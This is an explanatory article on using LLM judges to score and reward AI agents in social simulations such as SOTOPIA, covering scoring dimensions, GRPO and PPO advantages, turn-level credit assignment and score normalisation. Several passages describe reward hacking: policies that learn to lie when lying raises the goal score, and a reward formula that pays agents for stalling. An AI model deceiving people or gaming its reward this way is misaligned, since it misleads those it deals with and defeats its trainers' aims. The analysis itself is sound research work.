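# LLM judges as reward signals in multi-agent social simulation: scoring, normalisation, reliability and failure modes

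## Social simulations, LLM judges and rewards

In a multi-agent social simulation, large language models (LLMs) play characters who talk, bargain and try to persuade one another. Researchers use these simulations to test how well a model deals with other people, and increasingly to train it to do so better. Both uses require a measure of how a character behaved. Unlike a maths problem, a quarrel between flatmates has no answer to check against, so researchers usually give the transcript to another LLM, the judge, with instructions to score the behaviour.

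*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2026) states that most methods for training social agents rely on an LLM judge, often through a scoring scheme called SOTOPIA-EVAL. It also describes such judges as expensive, noisy and open to reward hacking, meaning an agent can learn to raise its score without behaving any better. A judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may therefore not be good enough for training. How far the scores can be trusted depends on what goes into the judge's prompt, what each score represents, and the arithmetic that converts it into a model update.

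### An episode: the sale of a chair

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built SOTOPIA, the text environment that SOTOPIA-EVAL is named after. In one scenario, both players read that one person is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100 and another is interested. The buyer's prompt adds a private goal of buying the chair for $80, and the seller's adds a private goal of selling it for $90, so no price satisfies both.

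The players also receive characters. GPT-4 drafted 40 of them, and the researchers corrected the implausible ones. Each has a name, an age, an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style, a piece of public information and a secret. How much of this profile the other player sees depends on the characters' relationship. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see none of it. Zhou and colleagues combined each of 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters, which gave them 450 tasks.

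An episode is one complete interaction, in which the players alternate turns of one action each. On each turn, a player speaks, gestures, acts physically, does nothing or leaves, and writes the content of the action as text. The episode ends when a player leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people could normally finish the tasks within it.

In training, the policy is the model that learns, and the partner is the model that plays the other character. The policy's score also depends on the partner's behaviour, so it shows only how well the policy does with that partner. In a scenario about finding a mutual friend, for example, GPT-4 failed because its partner, Llama-2-70b-chat, kept ignoring its questions.

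The judge has more information than either player had. Zhou and colleagues showed their human raters both characters' full goals and backgrounds, reminded them that the characters lacked this knowledge, and gave GPT-4 the same instructions when it served as judge. Suppose the chair sells for 85 dollars, five more than the buyer's target. The buyer would consider this a miss, but a reader who knows that the seller was holding out for 90 can see that the buyer did rather well. The extra knowledge makes the verdict fairer, but it also means that the policy can gain or lose points for reasons it could not have known during the conversation.

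### Seven dimensions

At the end of an episode, the judge scores each character on seven dimensions, so a chair sale between two characters produces fourteen scores. The table lists the original range for each dimension, with an example from the buyer's side.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge has to assess | In the chair sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | How close the price came to 80 dollars |
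| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and fitted the character's profile | Whether a timid buyer haggled timidly |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character gained information that was new and important to it | Learning the chair's age and condition |
| Relationship | -5 to 5 | Whether the interaction improved or damaged the relationship, and the character's standing or reputation | Whether the two parted on good terms |
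| Financial and material benefits | -5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, in the short term and the long | The worth of the chair against the price |
| Secret | -10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets and secret intentions | Whether the buyer let slip the 80-dollar target |
| Social rules | -10 to 0 | Whether the character broke moral rules, social norms or laws | Insulting the seller, or walking off with the chair |

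A character can lose points on the "secret" and "social rules" dimensions but can't earn any, because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and decency as a baseline.

For each dimension, the judge must write its reasoning in one field and then give an integer score in another. Under believability, for example, it has to check whether the character confuses its own identity, repeats the other character's words for no reason or is too polite for the occasion. Under goal completion, it has to restate the goal before assessing how far the character got. A reply about our buyer might note that the goal was 80 dollars, that the price was 85 and that the buyer talked the seller down from 100, and then give a 7.

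The instructions define only the ends of the scale, with 0 for minimal achievement and 10 for complete achievement, so they don't settle when a score should be 7 rather than 5. Zhou and colleagues gave their human raters some worked examples, which help a little. Reaching a mutual agreement should move the relationship score to 0 or 1, since a 5 is for strangers who become best friends and a -5 is for people who will never speak again. A free pizza and dessert are worth 1 point of material benefit. Under social rules, bad manners get a small deduction and a felony gets -10. Raters still have to use their own judgement in the middle of each scale, and adding a description of every band of scores to GPT-4's prompt did not bring its scores closer to people's.

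### Two cases that the definitions do not settle

Raters sometimes face a more basic difficulty than choosing between a 5 and a 7, because the transcript may not reveal what a character wanted. In one of the worked examples for human raters, Eli confesses a secret affair and affirms honesty in the relationship. Zhou and colleagues approve of the rater who counted this as good for the relationship, and they note elsewhere that revealing a secret can build trust. The secret dimension, however, depends on what characters *want* to keep private and whether they succeed in doing so. Eli failed if he still wanted to hide the affair, but if he had decided to confess, he no longer had a secret to keep and the score should be 0.

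Their own analysis contains a similar case. Two prisoners have a few minutes to talk, and one of them, Sasha, has the goal of persuading the other to confess. Sasha opens by admitting to having covered up a brother's crime. Zhou and colleagues present this as a model leaking its secret, which is the plain reading, but it also looks much like a persuasion tactic, in which Sasha confesses first to encourage the other to do the same. A judge could defensibly deduct several points or none.

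Lying causes the same problem for scores on social rules. He and colleagues applied SOTOPIA-EVAL to hidden-role games such as Werewolves, in which a few players must hide which side they are on. Their judge, Qwen3.8-27B, gave every model 0 on social rules, meaning no violations. Yet deceit was common. In a related set of games, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the speeches of one model at several stages of its training. When that model played the hidden side, it stated something it knew to be false in 7 to 20 percent of its speeches and accused a player it knew to be innocent in 17 to 40 percent.

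The zeros are reasonable, since playing a werewolf requires lying. But the instruction only tells the judge to decide whether the agent "violates any moral rules or laws", with no exception for games, so a more literal judge could have marked every liar down. The chair sale is somewhere between a game and ordinary life. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome. If our buyer invents a rival dealer who has the same chair for 70 dollars, people would disagree about whether that breaks social rules or is just haggling. For training, the judge must at least settle on one answer and apply it consistently, because otherwise the policy is punished in one episode for what earned it a good price in another.

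### What a score can be used for

Suppose the same buyer model plays the chair sale four times against the same seller, pays 82, 85, 87 and 88 dollars, and gets goal scores of 9, 7, 6 and 6 from the judge. The scores are made up, but the tie is realistic because an integer scale has to give some different prices the same score. These four scores can be used in several ways, some of which require more of the judge than others.

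The simplest use of a judge's scores is to report them. If a model playing the buyer averages 7, readers can compare that with other models' averages. This was the scores' original purpose. Zhou and colleagues reported an average goal score of 7.62 for GPT-4 and 4.10 for MPT-30b-chat, a much weaker model. If the judge is wrong, readers are misled, but no model changes as a result.

Filtering uses the scores to pick training examples. With a cut-off of 7, only the first two episodes stay, and the model learns to imitate them. Only whether a score reaches the cut-off matters, so the judge could swap the 9 and the 7 without changing the training set. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *SOTOPIA-π*, training a model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion.

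Choosing the best of several candidates does not change the model's weights. Partway through the conversation, the buyer's model drafts four replies, the judge scores each of them, and only the highest-scoring reply goes to the seller. This requires a score for an unsent message, but the SOTOPIA-EVAL instructions are for finished episodes.

A preference pair consists of a better and a worse output for the same dialogue history. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one. In *SDPO*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe building pairs in SOTOPIA by finding the turn where the conversation went wrong and pairing the bad output with a good one from the same point. They consider single turns a poor fit for social dialogue and compare longer segments instead. Preference pairs record which output scored higher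 but not by how much, so training treats 9 against 6 the same as 7 against 6.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a score, and shifts towards behaviour that scored higher, by an amount that depends on the size of the difference. This is the most demanding use of a judge, because the size of the gap between a 6 and a 7 has to be meaningful. The policy also produces new behaviour as it changes, so the judge has to score conversations unlike any that its designers checked.

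### From a score to a training update

Using a language model's verdict as a reward predates SOTOPIA. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) tried it with GPT-3, in an experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (as a description or a few examples), a text version of what the agent had done, and the question of whether this met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a 1 or a 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on that reward.

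Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-3's labels as rewards on the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, on classic two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and on a bargaining task called DealOrNoDeal. In the bargaining task, the objective was a style, such as "stubborn" or "competitive". GPT-3's labels matched the true objective about 90 percent of the time, and the resulting agents negotiated in the right style 80 percent of the time, against 84 percent for agents trained on the true reward. In a pilot study, ten people rated agents trained for the style they had chosen at 3.72 out of 5, and agents trained for the opposite style at 1.56. Kwon and colleagues listed the yes-or-no reward as a limitation. SOTOPIA's graded scores could address this limitation, and Zhou and colleagues suggested using them as rewards.

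Yu and colleagues set out the chair sale's ingredients in the standard notation. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is a rule that gives a probability to every possible next utterance, given the dialogue so far and the private goal; $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. In the simplest version it is the judge's goal score,

$$G = f(\tau, g),$$

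where $\tau$ is the whole episode, $g$ is the character's goal and $f$ is the judge. Any capable general-purpose model can fill the role of $f$. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), for instance, relies on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for goal scores on SOTOPIA tasks.

A raw reward is a poor guide to how the policy should change, because a 7 is good if the policy usually gets a 4 but bad if it usually gets a 9. Training methods therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward the policy would usually get, and call the difference the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the sampled behaviour more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, with the size of the advantage determining by how much.

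Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard choice, trains a second network to predict it. That network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it costly. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with it. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt (this $G$ is a count, not the goal score above) and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

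$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of sample $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. For the four chair sales, the rewards are 9, 7, 6 and 6. Their mean is 7, so the differences from the mean are +2, 0, -1 and -1. The squared differences average 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.63, 0, -0.82 and -0.82.

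The 82-dollar purchase becomes more probable, and the two worst bargains become less probable. The 85-dollar purchase has no direct effect, despite its respectable score, because it was exactly average for its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely about how an output compares with its peers. A judge that scores every output two points too high therefore does no harm, because the two points cancel.

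*OR Else* (2026) notes that results depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four, as statisticians often do with samples, reduces the top advantage from 1.63 to 1.41. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all four scores are identical. Identical scores still make every advantage 0, so the group provides no training signal, which is a real possibility when the judge scores in whole numbers.

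Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences when a group's scores are close together. Suppose another four episodes score 7, 6, 6 and 6. The mean is 6.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the best episode gets an advantage of +1.73. That is more than the 9 got in the first group, even though this episode leads by only one point. If the judge would have given it a 6 on a second reading, the policy has been updated strongly in response to noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this bias towards groups with little variation. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but the textbook notes that doing so gives less weight to prompts where nearly every attempt fails and a few succeed, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

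Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, have a different complaint, which is that a group average ignores how the conversation is going. By the sixth turn of one chair sale the seller may have come down to 83 dollars, while in another the buyer has just insulted the chair. The two buyers have very different prospects, yet an average over the group holds them to the same expectation. Wang and colleagues calculate that this adds a term to the variance of the update, in other words to its noisiness:

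$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert U_m\rVert^2 \left(V(s_{m-1}) - \mu_0 D_m\right)^2\right]$$

$V(s_{m-1})$ is the policy's true expected reward from the dialogue state before turn $m$, and $\mu_0 D_m$ is the value the group average implies for that turn. $U_m$ measures how strongly the turn affects the update to the model's weights. The term is never negative, and it grows as conversations that started alike diverge. Wang and colleagues therefore returned to PPO and its learned baseline. Their argument applies to groups of whole conversations. If every sample in a group continues the same dialogue history, the group's average is an estimate of $V$ for that state, and most of the problem goes away.

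Whole conversations are nonetheless a common unit for assigning rewards. He and colleagues play each starting position of a game eight times, standardise the eight results, and give all the policy's turns in a playthrough the same advantage. Their rewards come from the rules of the game, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge's scores. In the chair sale, everything the buyer said in the conversation that ended at 82 dollars would receive +1.63, including the argument that brought the price down, the remark about the weather, and any mistakes the seller overlooked.

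## Scoring single turns

An LLM judge is most reliable when it scores a whole episode, because the transcript then shows the outcome, such as what a chair sold for and how the buyer and seller parted. Training changes the probability of individual utterances, so it also requires an estimate of which ones were responsible for the episode's score.

Giving every turn in an episode the same advantage works in principle. Remarks about the weather are equally common in good and bad sales, so their rewards and penalties cancel out over enough episodes, while good arguments are more common in good sales. But this can take a very large number of episodes, because any one utterance accounts for little of the final score. A buyer might speak ten times in an episode, and the score also depends on how the seller happened to respond and on the judge's own noise. Several research groups have therefore tried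 to break the episode's score down into rewards for single turns.

### Quality and contribution

A score for a single turn could measure the utterance's quality, meaning whether it is clear, courteous, honest and in character, or its contribution, meaning how much it changed the outcome. People often confuse the two, but they can differ completely. If a buyer makes a polite, well-reasoned case for a lower price and the seller ignores it, the turn should score high on quality and zero on contribution.

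The invented rival dealer is the opposite case. Suppose the seller lowers the price from 92 to 85 after hearing of it. Many readers would mark the utterance down for dishonesty, but it may have done more for the buyer's goal than any other utterance in the conversation.

Reinforcement learning has an exact definition of contribution, which is the advantage from the previous section applied to one turn:

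$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the dialogue so far and $a$ is the utterance. $Q(s,a)$ is the average final score if the buyer says $a$ next, and $V(s)$ is the average final score if the buyer says whatever it usually says. If the buyer could expect a 5.5 before the lie and a 7 after it, the lie contributed 1.5. Both terms are averages over all the ways the conversation might have continued, but a transcript shows only one continuation.

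A policy trained only on the quality of its utterances can learn to sound impressive without advancing its goal. Yu and colleagues instead reward contribution to the goal, telling their judge to consider only how critical an utterance was, "not the quality of the utterance itself". A policy trained this way will learn to lie if lying works. Their final reward also adds contributions to the relationship and to knowledge but leaves out social rules, so the buyer loses no reward for inventing the dealer unless the lie harms the relationship.

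### Dividing up the score afterwards

Yu and colleagues start from conversations that GPT-4o held with itself in 100 scenarios. A judge gives each finished episode a score $G$. GPT-4o then reads the whole transcript again, along with one character's goal and background, and rates how important each of that character's utterances was. An utterance with no impact gets 0, a moderate impact earns 1 or 2, and a significant impact earns 3. These ratings become weights between 0 and 1, and the reward for turn $t$ is the weight times the episode's score:

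$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$$

A strong utterance in a failed conversation therefore still earns some reward, but less than it would in a successful one. When Yu and colleagues replaced the three-point scale with a finer ten-point one, the trained policy's goal score fell from 6.74 to 6.44.

These labels exist only for finished conversations, but the policy needs a reward for an utterance it has just drafted. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to predict the label from the utterance and the dialogue before it. They first train the policy to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, a step called behaviour cloning. The policy then drafts 16 replies to the same dialogue history, the reward model scores each one, and GRPO compares the scores.

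Yu and colleagues call this way of assigning rewards "direct" attribution and compare it with three other rules. Suppose our buyer speaks four times, ends up with a price of 85 dollars and receives a goal score of 7. The buyer greets the seller, points out a crack in one leg, invents the rival dealer, and accepts the seller's price. The judge rates these utterances 0, 2, 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0, 0.67, 1 and 0.33.

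| Rule | How it assigns the score of 7 | Greeting | Crack | Invented dealer | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every turn gets the full score | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Singular | The most critical turn gets everything | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Scaled | The turns share the score in proportion to their weights | 0 | 2.33 | 3.50 | 1.17 |
| Direct | Each turn gets the score times its own weight | 0 | 4.67 | 7 | 2.33 |

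*Sotopia-RL* defines the uniform rule in two ways. The main text gives every turn the full $G$, as in the table, but the appendix divides $G$ by the number of turns, which would give each of our buyer's turns 1.75. Under the appendix version, the same utterance receives less reward in a long conversation than in a short one, so a policy could learn to cut conversations short.

On SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios, policies trained with these rules reached goal scores of 5.61 (uniform), 6.64 (singular), 6.74 (scaled) and 7.21 (direct). The behaviour-cloned policy they all started from scored 6.76. Only direct attribution improved on that score, and the uniform rule lowered it by 1.15 points. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the four rules ranked in the same order, but the scaled rule also beat behaviour cloning.

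The failure of the uniform rule is rather surprising, because in theory it is the soundest of the four. A reward model trained with squared error learns to predict the average label for a given history and utterance. If the label is the final score, that average is $Q(s,a)$, and when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the result is close to the definition of contribution above. The likely problem is too little data. With conversations from only 100 scenarios, a reward model can learn which situations tend to end well, but not how 16 similar replies would change the ending. Its scores for those replies then differ mostly at random, and GRPO magnifies small differences. The judge's weights add a prior about which kinds of utterance matter, which the reward model can't learn from so little data.

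Direct attribution's lead over scaled attribution is less secure. Yu and colleagues suggest that the judge does better when the rewards don't have to add up to $G$. Under the scaled rule, a second strong argument takes reward away from the first. But when they used the reward models to pick the best of several replies from the behaviour-cloned policy, with no further training, the scaled rule scored higher, at 7.20 against 6.97 for direct.

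Asking only about importance is also flawed because an utterance can be important for the harm it did. If the buyer insults the chair and the seller walks away, the insult was the most critical turn in the conversation. The prompt for the singular rule explicitly includes bad impacts, so the insult would receive the episode's score, whatever it was. For direct attribution, Yu and colleagues partly guard against this by telling the judge to give low ratings when the other character responds badly. But the lowest rating is 0, so a harmful turn can't score below a harmless one rated 0.

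Yu and colleagues also tested how much it helps to show the judge the whole conversation when it labels each utterance. They trained one policy on labels from a judge given the full transcript and another on labels from a judge given only the dialogue up to each utterance. Both policies used the combined reward for goal, relationship and knowledge. The policy trained on full-transcript labels scored 7.81, while the other scored 6.69, slightly below behaviour cloning at 6.76.

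Hindsight helps even though the reward model never sees the ending. If a certain kind of offer tends to lead to agreement, the hindsight labels for such offers will be high on average, and the reward model learns that average. A judge that reads only the conversation so far has to predict how the other character will respond, and in this experiment its predictions were not useful as a training signal.

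### Scoring each turn as it happens

Wang and colleagues do score turns live, and their policy still improves. In SocialRL, a judge reads the dialogue so far and the newest reply, and assesses the reply on six dimensions:

- goal advancement
- strategic positioning, meaning the choice of tactic
- relational attunement, or how well the reply handles the other character's feelings
- persona consistency
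- contextual coherence
- turn quality, which covers being concise and natural and not stalling

For each dimension, the judge writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria that fit the situation, then decides whether the reply meets them. The score on dimension $i$ is the share of its $M_i$ criteria that the reply passes, and the turn's process reward is a weighted average of the six scores:

$$r_{t,i} = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} \text{pass}_{i,j}, \qquad R_{\text{process},t} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\, r_{t,i}$$

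The weights add up to 1 and change with the stage of the conversation. For the invented dealer, the judge might score goal advancement on whether the buyer gives the seller a reason to lower the price (pass), keeps up the pressure (pass) and makes a concrete offer (fail), for a score of 0.67. If the other five scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 and the weights are equal, the process reward is 0.78.

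SocialRL's list mixes measures of contribution to the outcome, such as goal advancement, with measures of quality, such as coherence. None of the six definitions mentions honesty. A judge could write a criterion for honesty under persona consistency if the buyer's profile describes a scrupulous person, but otherwise the lie goes unpenalised.

Wang and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail criteria are more stable than a rating on an abstract scale and let researchers see why a reply got its score. Both points seem reasonable. However, the judge writes the criteria after seeing the reply, so it may score two replies to the same history against different criteria. A score of 0.67 on easy criteria counts the same as 0.67 on hard ones.

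The total reward combines these process rewards with an outcome reward at the last turn $T$:

$$\tilde{R}_t = \begin{cases} 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t} & t < T \\ 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t} + 1 \cdot R_{\text{outcome}} & t = T \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues chose the values 0.3 and 1 using a validation set. Their judge scores goal achievement as either 1 or 0, and a 1 requires a quote in which the other character clearly agrees. Our buyer's 85-dollar purchase would score 0 because the goal was 80 dollars.

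The process rewards in this formula arrive every turn, so together they can outweigh the outcome. A process reward of 0.78 contributes 0.23 per turn, so five such turns are worth more than success. The formula therefore rewards the policy for delaying. If a deal is secure, closing it now earns 1.23. Rewards one turn later count for 95 percent as much, so an equally good extra turn before closing brings the total to $0.23 + 0.95 \times 1.23$, or about 1.40. The turn-quality dimension penalises stalling, but a stalling turn still increases the total if its process reward is above roughly 0.2.

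The value network $V_\phi$, which supplies PPO's learned baseline, then works out how much credit each turn deserves. Its predictions of the reward still to come produce a surprise for each turn, $\delta_t$, and an advantage that also counts later surprises:

$$\delta_t = \tilde{R}_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are 0.95, so a surprise one turn later is weighted at about 90 percent and a surprise five turns later at about 60 percent. Suppose the network predicts 1.2 before the buyer invents the dealer and 1.5 after the seller responds. The surprise is $0.23 + 0.95 \times 1.5 - 1.2$, or about 0.46. If the first prediction had already accounted for the seller giving in, the prediction would hardly have changed and the lie would have earned little credit.

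Live scoring probably works here, although it failed for Yu and colleagues, because the value network learns from the rewards that followed each point in earlier conversations, including the final outcome. The training signal therefore still includes hindsight, which comes from the network's predictions rather than the judge's labels.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the partner. They measured goal achievement as the percentage of conversations in which the policy clearly reached its goal.

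| Training | Goal achievement |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 57.9% |
| PPO with the outcome reward only | 53.2% |
| Multi-turn GRPO with all rewards | 53.4% |
| PPO with all rewards (SocialRL) | 63.3% |

With the same rewards, PPO beats multi-turn GRPO by 9.9 points, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument against group averages. Process rewards and a value network each add only about one point to the untrained model's score when used without the other.

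Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with Yu and colleagues' method, and it reached 60.5 percent against the same partner, 2.8 points behind SocialRL and well ahead of multi-turn GRPO. Yu and colleagues' method also uses GRPO, but each of its groups consists of replies to one history. Hindsight labels with a simple algorithm therefore achieve most of what SocialRL does on goals, but not on relationships, where the policy fell below the untrained model.

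A simpler way to score live is to ask the judge how far the character has got towards its goal, once before a reply and once after, and reward the change. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* describes a method of this kind, intended to fix the practice of giving every utterance the same goal-based reward. If the score is $s$ before the reply and $s'$ after it, the reward is

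$$r^{\text{goal}} = \frac{\hat{g} + 1}{2}, \qquad \hat{g} = \begin{cases} (s' - s)/(10 - s) & s' \ge s \\ (s' - s)/s & s' < s \end{cases}$$

The division expresses the change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If the invented dealer raises the buyer's score from 4 to 7, that is half of the possible improvement, and the reward is 0.75. A remark about the weather changes nothing and gets 0.5. An insult that lowers the buyer's score from 7 to 4 gets 0.29. Unlike importance ratings, this reward therefore separates harmful turns from irrelevant ones.

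The weakness is that a change between two scores contains the noise of both. When the researchers made trivial edits to a dialogue, such as adding a space, the variance of the judge's scores ranged from 0 to 0.6. They therefore use the goal reward only when the scores of several sampled replies vary by more than a threshold. Otherwise, the judge rates how well each reply follows a strategy that the policy wrote beforehand. The threshold that worked best was a variance of 0.3. Trivial edits can exceed that, so some differences that pass the test will still be noise.

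The complete method scored 7.65 on SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-4o as the partner, up from 7.11 for behaviour cloning. Most of that gain seems to come from training the policy to write better strategies. Training only the strategies gave 7.45, while training only the replies, where the turn-level reward applies directly, gave 7.20. But in a separate test, removing the goal reward from the complete method lowered its score from 7.63 to 7.21, so the reward contributes when both parts train together.

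### A plausible story or a causal estimate?

A judge that reads a finished transcript may credit a buyer's mention of a rival dealer for the seller's next price cut, even if the seller was lowering the price every turn and would have done so anyway. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that attribution by a language model is retrospective, based on the one outcome that occurred, and is not guaranteed to be accurate or fair. Such attribution can also miss an utterance that helped bring about a later success.

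Yu and colleagues found that different language models assign similar weights, with correlations above 0.7, and that people's ratings resemble GPT-4o's. This shows that readers of a transcript tend to interpret it similarly, but it doesn't answer this objection, because they would also agree if they shared a misconception about how negotiations work.

The training results are better evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, because direct attribution beat the uniform rule by 1.6 points. But a reward can be useful without being a correct causal estimate. The judge may give high weights to concrete offers and reasoned arguments wherever they appear, and a policy that makes more of them will usually do better. In that case, the judge is rewarding a kind of quality despite its instructions.

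The backward-looking part of the objection is also weaker than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues' policy trains on the reward model's predictions, not directly on the judge's labels. These predictions average over many conversations, and an offer that succeeded through luck in one will have failed in others like it. But averaging can't remove a systematic error, such as a tendency to credit whichever argument came just before the seller gave in.

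Finding out what an utterance really contributed requires going back and trying the conversation without it. Feng and colleagues do something close to this. For a conversation in which the agent spoke $n$ times, they take a subset $S$ of its utterances, keep those and the partner's replies to them, and delete the rest. They then let two models continue from the shortened history and score the results. The average score is the subset's value, $v(S)$. An utterance's credit is its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it:

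$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of utterance $i$ is the average amount it adds when the utterances join the conversation one at a time, taken over every possible order. Feng and colleagues give an example with three utterances, which can join in six orders. The second utterance adds 1.2 in the two orders where it joins first, 0.8 and 1.0 in the two where it joins in the middle, and 0.6 in the two where it joins last, so its Shapley value is 0.9. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, and utterances that contribute equally get equal credit.

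A conversation with 16 utterances has 65,536 subsets, so Feng and colleagues sample some of them and estimate the Shapley values by regression. They continue each sampled history twice and report about 196 simulated conversations for every real one, although their sampling formula implies nearly twice as many. The simulations don't have to be repeated, because a reward model then learns to predict the results.

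However, the guarantees apply to values computed from edited conversations, which can be unrealistic. Deleting the buyer's remark about the crack may leave the seller referring to a crack that nobody has mentioned, a situation a policy will never meet in practice. Keeping the partner's original replies also means that an utterance gets credit for a lucky response. Feng and colleagues then rescale the values within each conversation so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10, after which the credits no longer add up to the total gain. In one of their examples, a closing remark gets 0 even though it added 0.3. The best utterance in a hopeless conversation would also get the same 10 as the best utterance in a very successful one.

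On SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-4o as the partner, their policy scored 7.18, and a policy they trained with Yu and colleagues' code scored 6.68. Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 in the same setting, which would make the two methods about equal. The two scores for Yu and colleagues' method differ by about half a point. Direct attribution leads scaled attribution by about as much, so that lead may not mean much either.

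Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. Simulated continuations without Shapley values gave 6.89, and Shapley values without continuations gave 6.96. The second result is hard to interpret because, as they describe it, this variant uses the final score of the real conversation as the value of every subset. The formula would then give every utterance the same credit, just as the uniform rule does, so the description is presumably incomplete.

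*SDPO* uses a more natural kind of replay, which keeps the conversation intact up to a certain turn. It starts with conversations that scored below 7 on the goal. GPT-4o picks a critical turn that could have gone better, and the policy replays the conversation five times from just before it. If the best replay beats the original, GPT-4o selects the stretch of turns in the replay that made the difference, and the method pairs it with a stretch of the same length from the original. In one example, Isabelle wants to take an acquaintance camping but settles for a hotel near a park, for a goal score of 2. In the replay, Isabelle accepts the park but suggests a single night of camping later, and scores 6.

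Training then applies DPO to the two stretches:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left[\sum_{t=e}^{e+k} \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w \mid h_t^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs from the faulty turn $e$ to the end of the stretch. The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing versions, $h$ is the dialogue history, $y$ is the policy's output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Equal lengths matter because they cancel a normalising term that nobody can compute.

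Comparing whole conversations penalises every turn in the losing one, including those with nothing wrong with them. Comparing shorter pieces is meant to avoid this. With GPT-4o as the partner, a Llama-3.1-8B policy reached a goal score of 7.80 when trained on pairs of single turns, 8.00 and 8.02 with two methods that pair whole conversations, and 8.13 with stretches of conversation. These figures come from a single test run, so the lead of stretches over whole conversations is tentative. Single turns may have done worst because a good move often needs a follow-up before it helps.

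A successful replay does not prove that the chosen turn caused the problem. If scores varied only by chance, the best of five replays would beat the original five times out of six. The originals are also conversations that went badly, and some of them did so by chance. The pair is still usable for training because one version went better than the other, but it is weak evidence about what caused the difference.

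A proper estimate of an utterance's contribution to the final score would compare many continuations with the utterance against many without it. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, estimating that contribution with a standard error of 0.25 points takes about 128 conversations of each kind. Doing this for every turn in a training set would take far too much compute, but it is feasible for a few hundred turns, which would be enough to check whether the turns a judge rates as critical are the ones that change the outcome.

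## Putting the dimensions on a common scale

A buyer who gets an antique chair for 82 dollars but insults the seller scores well on goal completion and badly on relationship. Training on both dimensions usually means adding the two scores, and the result depends on how many points of goal completion make up for one lost point of relationship. Rescaling the scores before adding them sets that number, often without anyone having chosen it.

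### Four ways to rescale a score

The common methods all subtract one constant from the score $x$ and divide by another. They differ in where the constants come from.

| Method | Formula | Source of the constants | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal range | $(x - L)/(U - L)$ | The ends of the scale, $L$ and $U$, in the judge's instructions | The judge uses the full width of every scale |
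| Observed range | $(x - \min)/(\max - \min)$ | The lowest and highest scores in some set | The two extreme scores are not flukes |
| Dataset mean and standard deviation | $(x - \mu_D)/\sigma_D$ | A large collection of scored episodes | New scores will be spread like the old ones |
| Group mean and standard deviation | $(x - \mu_G)/\sigma_G$ | The samples drawn for one prompt | Differences within a group are real, however small |

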